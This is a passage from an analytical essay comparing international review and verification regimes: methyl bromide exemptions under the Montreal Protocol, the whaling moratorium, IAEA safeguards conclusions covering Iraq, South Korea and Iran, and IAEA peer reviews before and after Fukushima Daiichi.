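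The exemptions did shrink, according to the yearly amounts in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). The American exemption fell to 3,235 tonnes for 2010, 994 for 2012 and 235 for 2016, its last year. The European Community's fell from 4,393 tonnes in 2005 to none in 2009. This suggests that many American growers could have switched to alternatives sooner, though their crops, climate and regulations differed from Europe's. By 2024 the only remaining request from a developed country was Canada's, for 2.85 tonnes to treat a strawberry nursery.

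The American government sometimes allowed less than the Parties had granted. For 2007 it allowed 6,231 of the 6,749 tonnes available because more users had adopted alternatives, according to an official announcement on SeedQuest, an agricultural news site. The falling totals are an imperfect measure of progress because some users were drawing on old stocks. The committee suspects that about 1,000 tonnes of unreported stocks remain worldwide.

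### The whaling moratorium

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, was meant to conserve whales so that the whaling industry could develop in an orderly way. It created the International Whaling Commission, in which each member state has one vote. For decades the Commission set catch limits that were far too high, and whalers drove several species close to extinction. In the 1970s it adopted stricter rules, but these required estimates of how fast each population could grow, and scientists often could not agree on them.

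In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Its Scientific Committee, made up of scientists nominated by governments and invited experts, had not recommended a general ban. The Commission committed to keeping the ban under review on the best scientific advice and, by 1990 at the latest, to assessing its effects on whale populations and considering other limits.

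Under the promise, the Commission had to consider new limits but did not have to adopt any. The promise also did not specify a population size or other result that would end the ban.

The Scientific Committee spent the following years on a new method for calculating catch limits, the Revised Management Procedure. The Commission asked for a method that would keep catch limits fairly stable from year to year, carry very little risk of depleting a population, and allow the highest catch compatible with those aims. Several teams of scientists developed competing methods and tested them on computer simulations of whale populations over a hundred years. The simulations included cases where surveys counted too many whales, whalers had under-reported past catches, or the environment deteriorated.

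The method they chose needs only survey estimates of the number of whales and the history of catches. It sets the catch limit at zero if a population appears to be below 54 per cent of its size before whaling. Uncertain surveys lead to lower limits, and the limit is phased out if nobody carries out new surveys. The scientists therefore had to show that the method would be safe across the plausible range of growth rates, but did not have to settle their old disagreement about those rates.

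### The refusal in 1993

In 1993 the Scientific Committee unanimously recommended the completed procedure, but the Commission declined to adopt it. The committee's chairman, the British biologist Philip Hammond, resigned, writing that he could see no point in having a scientific committee if the Commission treated its unanimous advice on such an important matter with contempt.

A year later the Commission accepted the procedure in principle, but would not use it to set catch limits until members agreed on a wider scheme for inspecting and observing whaling. Talks on that scheme reached an impasse in 2006, and the Commission has never used the procedure to set a commercial catch limit.

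Whaling states and many of the scientists concluded that the Commission had ignored science. They have a strong argument from the texts, because the Convention requires catch limits to be based on scientific findings and the Commission promised in its 1982 decision to hold a review based on scientific advice. The Commission had also set the aims of the new method, then refused the result when the scientists met those aims.

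Opponents of whaling replied that the procedure only calculated how many whales people could safely catch if everyone obeyed the limit. The industry's history gave them good reason to doubt that everyone would. A few months after the 1993 vote, Russian scientists began to reveal that Soviet fleets had secretly killed protected whales, and later research put the unreported Soviet catch at nearly 180,000. A safe catch limit is not much use if nobody can tell whether whalers exceed it, so it was reasonable to want international observers and reliable catch records first.

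Some governments, including Australia's, also objected to commercial whaling on ethical grounds, because of the suffering it causes or because they thought it wrong to kill whales for profit. Governments are entitled to vote on such grounds, but the 1982 decision did not mention them, so states that had accepted the ban as a temporary, scientific measure could fairly complain that the conditions had changed. The ethical objection also made the talks on inspection less sincere, because a government that would oppose whaling under any inspection scheme had no reason to help design one that worked.

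### Norway, Iceland and Japan

The Convention allows a state to exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Norway did so in 1982 and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. It calculates its own catch limits using a version of the Commission's procedure with a less cautious setting.

Iceland had not objected to the ban. It left the Commission in 1992 and returned in 2002 with a reservation against the ban, which the members accepted by a margin of one vote. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

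Japan objected at first but withdrew its objection under American pressure. It then caught whales under a clause that lets governments issue permits for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify as research. In 2018 Japan proposed allowing commercial catches from abundant populations and making it easier to change the rules, but the Commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, with limits that it says follow the Commission's procedure. It also stopped whaling in the Antarctic.

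All three countries therefore resumed whaling without the Commission's approval, and two of them set their limits with some form of the method it had declined to use. By refusing, the Commission kept the worldwide ban in place but lost the chance to supervise those hunts.

### Who had to agree, and what happened if nobody did

Both agreements made the restriction the default, but the rules for changing it were different.

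| | Methyl bromide | Whaling |
|---|---|---|
| If members do not agree | No exemption for that year | Catch limits stay at zero |
| Agreement needed to relax the restriction | Consensus in practice, though the rules allow a two-thirds vote | Three-quarters of the votes cast |
| How long a relaxation lasts | Usually one year | Until the Commission changes it or its term ends |
| How a dissenting state can escape | Withdraw from the treaty | Object within 90 days, or withdraw |

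The countries that opposed the methyl bromide exemptions had the stronger formal position, because without a decision the United States would have received no exemption. But they had to consider that the United States might then leave the treaty or ignore the ban, which could do them much more harm than allowing a few thousand tonnes of the pesticide. The default ban therefore gave them leverage only to the extent that the Parties were willing to let it take effect.

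The committee's recommendation still mattered in these negotiations. When the Parties deadlocked in Prague, its figure for the United States was the amount both sides could accept for the time being. The yearly deadline also helped, as it had with inhalers, because growers had to justify each exemption again while their competitors adopted alternatives.

For whaling, the three-quarters rule let a minority keep the ban. In 2006 the Commission declared, by 33 votes to 32, that the moratorium was no longer necessary. The ban stayed in place because lifting it would have taken about 49 of those 65 votes. Opponents of the declaration accused Japan of using aid to win support from small states, so the vote is an unreliable measure of opinion. But it does show that by then supporters of the moratorium lacked the three-quarters majority needed to renew it.

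If the 1982 decision had set an expiry date, opponents of whaling would have needed the same three-quarters majority to extend the ban. Just over a quarter of the members could then have let it lapse, whatever the scientists had found about the whales.

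## The IAEA's yearly finding that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity

In the disease campaigns, some officials concealed cases, but the infection usually spread until someone noticed it. A secret uranium plant shows far fewer signs, and the government running it may be working hard to mislead inspectors. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, nevertheless certifies that dozens of states have no such plant. It calls this finding the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. The finding has to be renewed each year, like an exemption for methyl bromide.

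### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the IAEA uses to verify that states do not turn nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The state reports how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they can count, weigh and measure, and rely on seals and cameras between visits. They aim to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which the Agency takes to be 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

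Iraq had such an agreement, and before the 1991 Gulf War the Agency regularly found its declared material in order. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret weapons programme, including plants for enriching uranium. Inspectors had been visiting one of the sites, Tuwaitha, for years, but some of the work there had taken place in buildings they did not routinely enter.

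The earlier findings were accurate, but they covered only what Iraq had declared. Inspectors distinguish between the correctness of a declaration, meaning that the listed material is there, and its completeness, meaning that nothing is missing from the list. The Agency already had the legal authority to check both. It could even demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had little information about where to look.

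### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the Agency's 35-member Board of Governors approved a model for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. Accepting it is voluntary, but a state that accepts it must declare much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its exports of specialised equipment, related research that uses no nuclear material, and its plans for the next ten years. A secret programme needs many of these things, so a state hiding such a programme must keep many more false statements consistent.

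The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any building on a declared nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' if they are already there. Elsewhere they generally need a specific question to resolve or a reason to take environmental samples. The state can cover equipment or restrict the inspectors' route to protect commercial and military secrets, as long as inspectors can still answer their question.

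The IAEA believes the protocol significantly improves its ability to verify that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For a state without the protocol, the IAEA reports only that *declared* material remained in peaceful use.

### From declarations to a conclusion

Analysts start with the state's declarations, checking them against one another and against outside records. If a foreign company reports selling the state special steel or pumps, for example, the state should be able to explain what it did with them.

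Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths to collect environmental samples. Laboratories can analyse single uranium particles too small to see, and the mix of isotopes shows whether someone has enriched the uranium and by how much. Removing every particle from a building is very difficult, so a sample can reveal work that ended years earlier. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA described man-made uranium particles that inspectors had found at three undeclared places in Iran.

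Satellite images can show a new building, unusual security or earth-moving at a site that inspectors have asked to visit. Analysts also read scientific papers, company websites and trade data, and receive information from other governments, some of it from intelligence services.

A team responsible for the state then considers all of this together. It works out the routes the state could use to obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting fuel from a declared reactor or building a secret enrichment plant, and looks for signs of each. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls this evaluation of all available information essential to the finding.

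An inconsistency does not prove cheating. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran said had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The Agency compared them with samples from Pakistan, the source of the parts, and concluded that most of the particles had probably come from there. Checking Iran's explanation took about two years and required Pakistan's help. The Agency withholds the broader conclusion while important questions of this kind remain open.

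Once its evaluation is complete, the Agency reports that it has found no indication that the state diverted declared material and no indication of undeclared material or activities, and "on this basis" it concludes that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. Finding no indication of undeclared activity is strong evidence that there was none only if inspectors would probably have detected it, and the Agency publishes no estimate of that probability. An estimate would be hard to defend, since a government can adapt its concealment to the inspectors' methods.

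The Agency's own staff both search for undeclared activity and judge what they find. Its director general presents the results to the Board each June in the Safeguards Implementation Report, but the public sees only a summary. The evaluations of individual states are confidential, which encourages states to share sensitive information but prevents outside experts from checking the reasoning. By contrast, the smallpox commissions sent outsiders to examine the evidence, although the commissions had ties to the eradication campaign.

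A state with this finding can get lighter routine inspections, for example of its spent reactor fuel. The fuel contains plutonium, but nobody can use the plutonium in a bomb without a reprocessing plant to extract it. If the Agency is confident that a state has no hidden plant, it can take up to a year to notice missing spent fuel, instead of three months. The lighter inspections depend on the finding, so if it were wrong, the Agency would have missed undeclared activity and would also be checking the declared fuel less often.

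### A finding that lasts one year

The table shows what the IAEA concluded about the 190 states where it applied safeguards in 2024, after more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agreements in force, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Both agreements in force, evaluation continuing | 61 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
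| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities |
| The five recognised nuclear powers | 5 | Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as agreed |

For 2025, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

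The 15 states for which the IAEA draws no conclusion are mostly small and unlikely to be building bombs. But they have an old form of agreement that, as the IAEA explained in 2025, does not require them to give it even an initial report on their nuclear material. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness, and the Agency stopped drawing conclusions for these states. If it had assumed they were harmless, its finding would have reflected their reputation rather than its own evidence.

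The Agency sets no deadline for a first broader conclusion. Industrialised states that accepted the protocol early typically waited four or five years. Japan's protocol took effect in December 1999, and the Agency has drawn the conclusion for it every year since 2004, according to Shimizu (2026), in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*. Others waited much longer. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, but its first broader conclusion was for 2024. The United Arab Emirates waited about 12 years and had held the conclusion for three years running by 2024, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *UAE nuclear facilities used for "peaceful purposes," report concludes*.

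A state can also lose the conclusion without doing anything wrong. Ukraine used to hold it, but Russia's invasion has left inspectors unable to verify some of the material Ukraine had declared. In 2025 the Agency found no sign that Ukraine was misusing nuclear material, and the European Union praised Ukraine's cooperation. The Agency still drew only the narrower conclusion. This is harsh on Ukraine but seems right, because other governments could learn nothing about the current year from a certificate that continued despite a loss of access.

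No state is publicly known to have run a secret weapons programme while it held the conclusion, but this is weak evidence that the Agency would catch a state determined to cheat. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with a weapons programme to hide can refuse it, and most of the 75 states probably had no interest in a bomb.

### South Korea's experiments

South Korea provides some evidence about smaller violations. Its Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004. That August, while preparing its first expanded declaration, the government told the Agency that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. They had produced about 200 milligrams, enriched to about 10 per cent on average and 77 per cent at most. Inspectors also learned that scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in the early 1980s and had made uranium metal without declaring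 it.

The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The amounts were far too small for a weapon, and the Agency found no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board shared the director general's serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council. Some critics thought the Board had been lenient with an American ally, since it found Iran in non-compliance a year later. Iran's concealment had been far more extensive, but a formal finding against South Korea would have made it easier to argue that the same rules applied to everyone.

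The Agency was already suspicious because samples had shown traces of plutonium and South Korea had turned down requests to visit its laser laboratories before the protocol took effect. But South Korea disclosed the enrichment mainly because it had to make a fuller declaration and knew that inspectors would soon have the right to check it. The protocol can therefore work partly by making disclosure safer than concealment. It is unclear whether inspectors would have found 200 milligrams of uranium if the government had kept quiet.

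South Korea received its first broader conclusion in 2008, after the Agency spent about four years investigating these experiments and evaluating the rest of its programme. The earlier violations delayed the conclusion but did not prevent it.

### The argument over judgement

Under its old rules, the Agency planned inspections mainly around the facilities a state had declared. Two states with the same kind of reactor received much the same number of visits, even if only one had the skills and equipment to extract plutonium. The Agency wanted to plan its work around each state as a whole, which it calls the state-level approach. From 2012, Russia led the opposition to extending it.

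Russia feared that officials would decide how closely to inspect a state based on their opinion of its government. It also objected to the use of information from third parties, in practice mainly Western intelligence, which a state under suspicion might not be able to see or rebut. Several other states, including Argentina, Brazil and Iran, wanted clearer limits on what the Agency could consider and a greater role for member states in approving it.

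The Agency set out the approach in a report in 2013 and answered the objections in a much longer document in 2014. It said that the approach gave it no new legal rights and that it would apply the same process to every state. It also listed the six factors it could use to distinguish between states:

- the safeguards agreements in force and the Agency's latest conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
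- the competence of its national system for tracking nuclear material
- the Agency's ability to carry out particular checks there
- the state's cooperation with the Agency
- the Agency's past experience in the state

It left out the state's political system and its presumed intentions, and promised to check information from third parties before relying on it.

This answered much of the criticism. A published list lets a state challenge a decision based on a factor that isn't on it, and the Agency might not have produced one without Russia's objections. But factors such as cooperation and past experience still leave room for judgement, and member states cannot see how the Agency weighs them in another state's confidential evaluation. Returning to uniform inspections would not solve the problem, because the broader conclusion also requires officials to judge whether they have looked hard enough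 for undeclared activity. A 2025 IAEA report records that member states had welcomed the 2014 clarifications, but the European Union was still asking for more information about the approach in June 2026.

### Transition Day

The 2015 nuclear deal lifted sanctions on Iran in exchange for limits on its nuclear activities (Reuters, *Factbox-Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, 2026). The deal made two IAEA findings conditions for easing those sanctions.

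The first finding covered only whether Iran had completed a list of steps, such as dismantling about two-thirds of its centrifuges, sending most of its enriched uranium abroad and disabling the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Under the Security Council resolution on the deal (reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), seven earlier resolutions would terminate without a further vote as soon as the Council received the Agency's report. The Agency confirmed the steps on 16 January 2016, six months after negotiators reached the deal, and the resolutions lapsed that day.

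The second finding was the broader conclusion. The deal set a Transition Day for eight years after it took effect in October 2015, or sooner if the Agency reported this conclusion for Iran. On that day, the European Union would end more of its sanctions, the United States would seek to repeal some of its own, UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme would expire, and Iran would seek to ratify its Additional Protocol, which it had agreed to apply provisionally in the meantime.

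The clause gave Iran a reason to cooperate with inspectors, since a clean finding would bring Transition Day and its sanctions relief sooner. The incentive was modest, because a first conclusion could easily take most of the eight years. The clause also protected Iran if the Agency never reached that conclusion, because Transition Day would arrive in October 2023 at the latest. The other governments accepted this deadline even if the Agency still had serious doubts by then.

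The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. The IAEA never drew the broader conclusion for Iran, and it had doubts by the time the UN missile restrictions expired on schedule on 18 October 2023. Iran was then enriching uranium to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The European Union and Britain kept the sanctions they had promised to lift, on the grounds that Iran had broken the deal.

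Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, later argued that a country's nuclear activities were no cause for concern as long as the Agency was monitoring them. The blog Soldier of the Pen (2025) replied that there is no cause for concern once the Agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The reply is stronger, since the Agency was monitoring Iraq too.

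### Sanctions return and inspectors lose access

The deal included a mechanism, called snapback, for reinstating the UN sanctions. If a member of the deal complained of serious violations, the old resolutions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto continued suspension, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

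On 12 June 2025 the Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, according to the IAEA (2026). Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August, and sanctions returned in late September. The *U.S. Statement* to the Board that November treated six earlier resolutions as back in force.

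Russia and China did not accept this, arguing that the European states had broken their own commitments under the deal and so had no right to use the mechanism. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that in September 2026 they again rejected the legitimacy of the UN committee meant to oversee the sanctions, which blocked its work. Three weeks later, the United States was seeking a separate multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). The snapback could not make Russia and China enforce the sanctions, even though it could restore the legal texts without their consent.

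The Agency has been careful not to claim more than it can establish. In the summer of 2025 it lost track of 440 kilograms of Iran's highly enriched uranium, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. It has not concluded that Iran diverted this uranium, and it reported for 2025 that it could draw no conclusion about the material. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the Board's resolution of June 2026, states only that the Agency cannot verify that no diversion took place. It passed by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions.

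The Board was much slower to act on its finding of non-compliance. The Agency's statute obliges the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council, but the Board put this off in June and September 2025 to give Iran more time, according to a statement published by the UK government (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with China, Russia and Niger opposed. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The delay makes this charge easier to believe, because the Board had visibly chosen the timing for diplomatic reasons. But the charge is about what governments did with the finding, and is not evidence that the inspectors were wrong about the uranium traces.

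A second war began in February 2026. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end it on 14 June, which opened 60 days of negotiations, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). A week later the American vice president said Iran had agreed to invite inspectors back (AFP's *Iran agreed to invite IAEA inspectors back into country*, 2026). By September the two sides were exchanging strikes again, and Iran maintained that inspections were impossible during a war.

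In November the Agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards access (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In the previous quarter it had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Western governments cited the director general's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from reaching the bombed sites.

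Even if Iran admits the inspectors, they cannot resume where they left off. Seals and cameras had given the Agency a continuous record of the uranium. Without it, inspectors will have to find the material, measure it and compare the total with what Iran had in June 2025. Some of it may lie under rubble. If the total falls short, they will have to work out whether the bombing destroyed the rest or someone removed it.

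## IAEA peer safety reviews and the Fukushima Daiichi accident

The IAEA also reviews the safety of nuclear power, but only at a government's invitation, and the government can limit what the reviewers look at. These are called peer reviews because the reviewers do the same kind of work in other countries. In 2007 one team reviewed Japan's nuclear regulator and noticed several of the weaknesses that contributed to the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. Japan did little about them. The team also made a serious mistake in judging that the regulator was effectively independent.

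### Reviews of plants and reviews of regulators

An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines the operation of a particular power plant, concentrating on management and staff performance. The IAEA launched these missions in 1982 and conducts six to eight a year, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*. A separate kind of IAEA review covers a site's protection against natural hazards.

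The host asks for a mission 18 to 24 months ahead. About a year before it starts, the team leader spends three days at the plant to agree on arrangements, and the plant then assesses itself and prepares an information package. The IAEA (2023) describes the mission as a technical exchange, not an inspection or an audit, and lets the host plant tailor the areas the mission covers. The long notice gives staff time to prepare, which is useful if the aim is to improve the plant but also makes problems easier to hide.

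The mission lasts about two weeks. The reviewers compare what they find with the IAEA's safety standards, which represent an international consensus on good practice. The IAEA's *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) Mission* (2015) states on its cover that the report becomes public within 90 days unless the host government objects. A smaller team usually returns within two years to check progress.

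The Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) sends senior regulators to examine another country's nuclear safety laws and regulator. They record good practices and make nonbinding recommendations and suggestions.

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments also review one another. Each member regularly submits a national report, answers questions from other members and discusses the report with a group of them. The group can identify challenges for a country to work on but cannot penalise it for not addressing them. One challenge for Japan was to host more IAEA missions, and Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority responded in its *Convention on Nuclear Safety National Report of Japan* (2025).

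### The 2007 mission to Japan

Japan's nuclear regulator at the time was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), founded in 2001. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) describes a six-day review of NISA in June 2007 by ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator. Japan had asked them to cover nuclear power plant safety but not radiation protection. The experts relied on NISA's self-assessment, its documents, interviews, and a visit to one plant to watch an inspection.

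The IAEA reviewers praised Japan's comprehensive legal framework and NISA's thorough investigations of major incidents. They also praised a system that let workers report problems directly to the regulator. Some of the workers' 36 reports had exposed failings, including falsified data at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi.

In one chapter of its report, the team concluded that Japan's regulations and standards covered "all aspects of the safety for nuclear power plants". But in another, it noted that no regulation dealt with accidents worse than those a plant was designed to withstand, because Japan already considered its plants "adequately safe". Companies prepared for such accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA "continue to develop" its approach to them, a mild response to such a large gap.

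IAEA standards require a regulator to be effectively independent of anyone who promotes nuclear power. NISA was attached to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, and both the agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power. The team nevertheless found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. Its main evidence was that the law required the minister to put safety first and that the ministry had based its strategy on this priority. The report also mentions that many NISA officials were ministry generalists who could expect to move to other departments, but it treats this as a problem of lost expertise rather than divided loyalty.

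The team was more critical of the division of work. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote many of the safety guides and checked NISA's licensing reviews, while a third body carried out some of the inspections. The team called their responsibilities "intertwined" and recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Commission. It also found that inspectors could inspect only at times set by law, and otherwise depended in some cases on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. It recommended giving them the authority to inspect at any time. The team also noticed that incidents at foreign plants had usually not led to action in Japan.

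The executive summary lists five matters that deserved high priority. They include the confused roles, but not the inspectors' limited access or the missing rules on severe accidents.

Japan resolved the overlap between the two bodies only after the accident, when it replaced both. According to the IAEA's 2015 report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the suggestion on severe accidents "did not stimulate further efforts". In 2016 a Japanese regulator acknowledged that the country had never acted on the finding about inspections either.

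### What went wrong at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's connection to the power grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and emergency generators started, but the tsunami that followed flooded the plant and knocked out almost all the remaining power. Without cooling, the fuel in three reactors melted. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

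The original design allowed for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height observed at a nearby port after the Chilean earthquake of 1960. TEPCO later used a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002, which relied on historical records and assumed that no earthquake off Fukushima would cause a tsunami. In 2009 this method gave a height of 6.1 metres, so TEPCO raised some pump motors.

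In 2002 a government research body proposed a model that allowed for large earthquakes along the whole offshore trench. TEPCO also used this model in 2008 to calculate the effect of a magnitude 8.3 earthquake off Fukushima, and got a tsunami of about 15 metres, close to the height of the one that struck in 2011. TEPCO and other utilities asked the engineering society to review the model, and the review was still under way when the tsunami came. It was reasonable to check such an uncertain result, but much less reasonable to leave the emergency generators unprotected in the meantime. NISA did not require TEPCO to act promptly.

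The Japanese parliament set up its own commission. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It also found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity.

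The IAEA is less harsh. In its account, operators, regulators and the government all assumed that Japanese plants were so safe that a severe accident was unthinkable, so nobody questioned whether they were safe enough. The two explanations are compatible, since a regulator close to an industry easily comes to share its assumptions. The remedies differ, though, because training might correct a mistaken assumption but is unlikely to end collusion.

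### What the reviewers could have caught

The 2007 team could not have seen TEPCO's calculation of a 15-metre tsunami, because the company made it the following year. But the earthquake model behind it was already five years old in 2007. If the parliamentary commission is right, NISA also knew by then that flooding could cut off the plant's power. The reviewers might have learned of this if they had asked how NISA dealt with tsunamis.

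The IRRS team's job did not include checking the sea defences of a particular plant. The team visited Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, a TEPCO plant on the opposite coast from Fukushima Daiichi. The IAEA's *Peer Review and Advisory Services Calendar* lists an OSART mission there in November 2004 but has no report of it to download. On 16 July 2007, about two weeks after the IRRS team left Japan, an earthquake struck Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Trend reported that it "very significantly exceeded" what the plant's designers had allowed for. IAEA experts returned in early 2008 and confirmed that the parts important to safety had no significant damage (World Nuclear News' *Follow-up IAEA mission publishes findings* (2008)). None of these missions went to Fukushima Daiichi.

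One relevant weakness was within the 2007 team's remit. Japanese operators had to review the safety of each plant at least every ten years, but they did not have to reconsider natural hazards such as tsunamis. In 2015, the IAEA identified this as a departure from international practice. The 2007 team examined the same ten-year reviews and asked for a single summary report on each plant, but concluded that all important safety matters regularly received due attention.

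The team did see the missing rules on severe accidents, the restricted inspections and the confused responsibilities, but it had no power to make Japan act. Stronger rules on severe accidents might have reduced the damage. TEPCO had not trained its staff for a long loss of power, and had assumed in its guidelines that electricity would soon return. But the accident came less than four years after the mission, and nobody can be sure that new rules would have improved equipment and training in time.

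The reviewers wrongly judged NISA to be independent, so a binding review would have certified it as such. The team even had the impression that NISA tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them, and it encouraged more mutual trust. The parliamentary commission, however, found that NISA deferred to the industry. Both may have been partly right, since an agency can be strict about paperwork and still hesitate to demand expensive changes.

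The team had only six days and relied heavily on what NISA chose to present. Its members were fellow regulators on a visit meant for mutual learning. The smallpox campaign, by contrast, deliberately chose some commissioners who doubted the claim they were judging.

### Advice or certification?

Supporters of peer review reply that these missions exist to improve safety, not to certify it. The 2007 report describes the IRRS as a "mutual learning mechanism" and warns against comparing countries by the number of recommendations they receive. A plant manager who invites experts to find weaknesses has a reason to show them what is going badly, but would have a reason to hide it if the plant's licence depended on their verdict.

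Some evidence suggests that the advice works. The IAEA analysed 35 OSART follow-up missions from 2012 to 2018 and found that operators acted promptly on the recommendations. But the IAEA was assessing its own programme, and only at plants that had hosted a follow-up. Prompt action also does not show that the reviewers found the most dangerous problems.

The defence is persuasive for specific advice, such as letting inspectors enter a plant at any time. It is weaker for general statements that governments and companies can use as endorsements. In January 2009 an OSART visited the Kansai Electric Power Company's Mihama plant. The IAEA (2009) reported that the plant's managers were committed to improving safety, and cited a declaration by the company's president as clear evidence. Describing NISA as "effectively independent" went further, because it was a finding that Japan met a particular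 IAEA standard, and people outside the process could hardly be expected to read that as friendly advice.

### Reforms after the accident

In June 2011 the IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, proposed international safety reviews of randomly selected power plants. Random selection would have taken away the host's power to decide whether and when reviewers came. That September, the IAEA's members unanimously endorsed an Action Plan that only encouraged states to host reviews voluntarily. Governments did request OSART missions more often after the accident, and the IAEA paid more attention to accident management and safety culture during those missions.

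Switzerland also tried to strengthen the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It proposed an amendment that would have required members to design new plants to prevent long-term contamination outside the site, and to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. This would have given members a firmer standard to apply when they reviewed one another's reports. Several states with large nuclear industries, including the United States, opposed the amendment.

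In February 2015 the members instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but does not bind them. They agreed to take the principles into account in their national reports, and Japan's 2025 report has a section on them. A government that falls short of the principles may therefore have to explain why to the other members, but they still cannot make it change anything.

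### IAEA missions and Japanese restarts

The IAEA review that came closest to influencing a restart took place in January 2012. Most Japanese reactors were idle, and NISA had told operators to run "stress tests" of how well their plants would withstand extreme earthquakes and tsunamis. At Japan's request, an IAEA team examined NISA's instructions and its method of reviewing the results, and visited the Ohi plant to see an example. The team found the process "generally consistent" with IAEA standards. It also recommended that NISA eventually require comprehensive plans for severe accidents, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Japan's stress tests*.

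Two reactors at Ohi restarted that July, while NISA was still the regulator. The finding probably helped the government defend the restarts, but the team had assessed the method and had not certified that Ohi was safe.

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is separate from the economy ministry and took over the Nuclear Safety Commission's role. Under rules in force since July 2013, an operator must obtain the NRA's approval before restarting a reactor. The IAEA has no formal part in this decision. By the end of March 2025 operators had sought approval for 27 reactors, and 14 had returned to commercial operation. The reviews can take years. The operator of Onagawa 2 applied in December 2013, received the main approval in February 2020 and resumed commercial operation in December 2024, according to JAIF (2026), an industry association.

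In November 2024 the NRA refused permission for Tsuruga 2 because nobody could rule out that a fault on the site was connected to a fracture zone directly beneath the reactor building. The uncertainty counted against the plant's operator, whereas uncertainty about the 15-metre tsunami had let TEPCO put off protecting Fukushima Daiichi.

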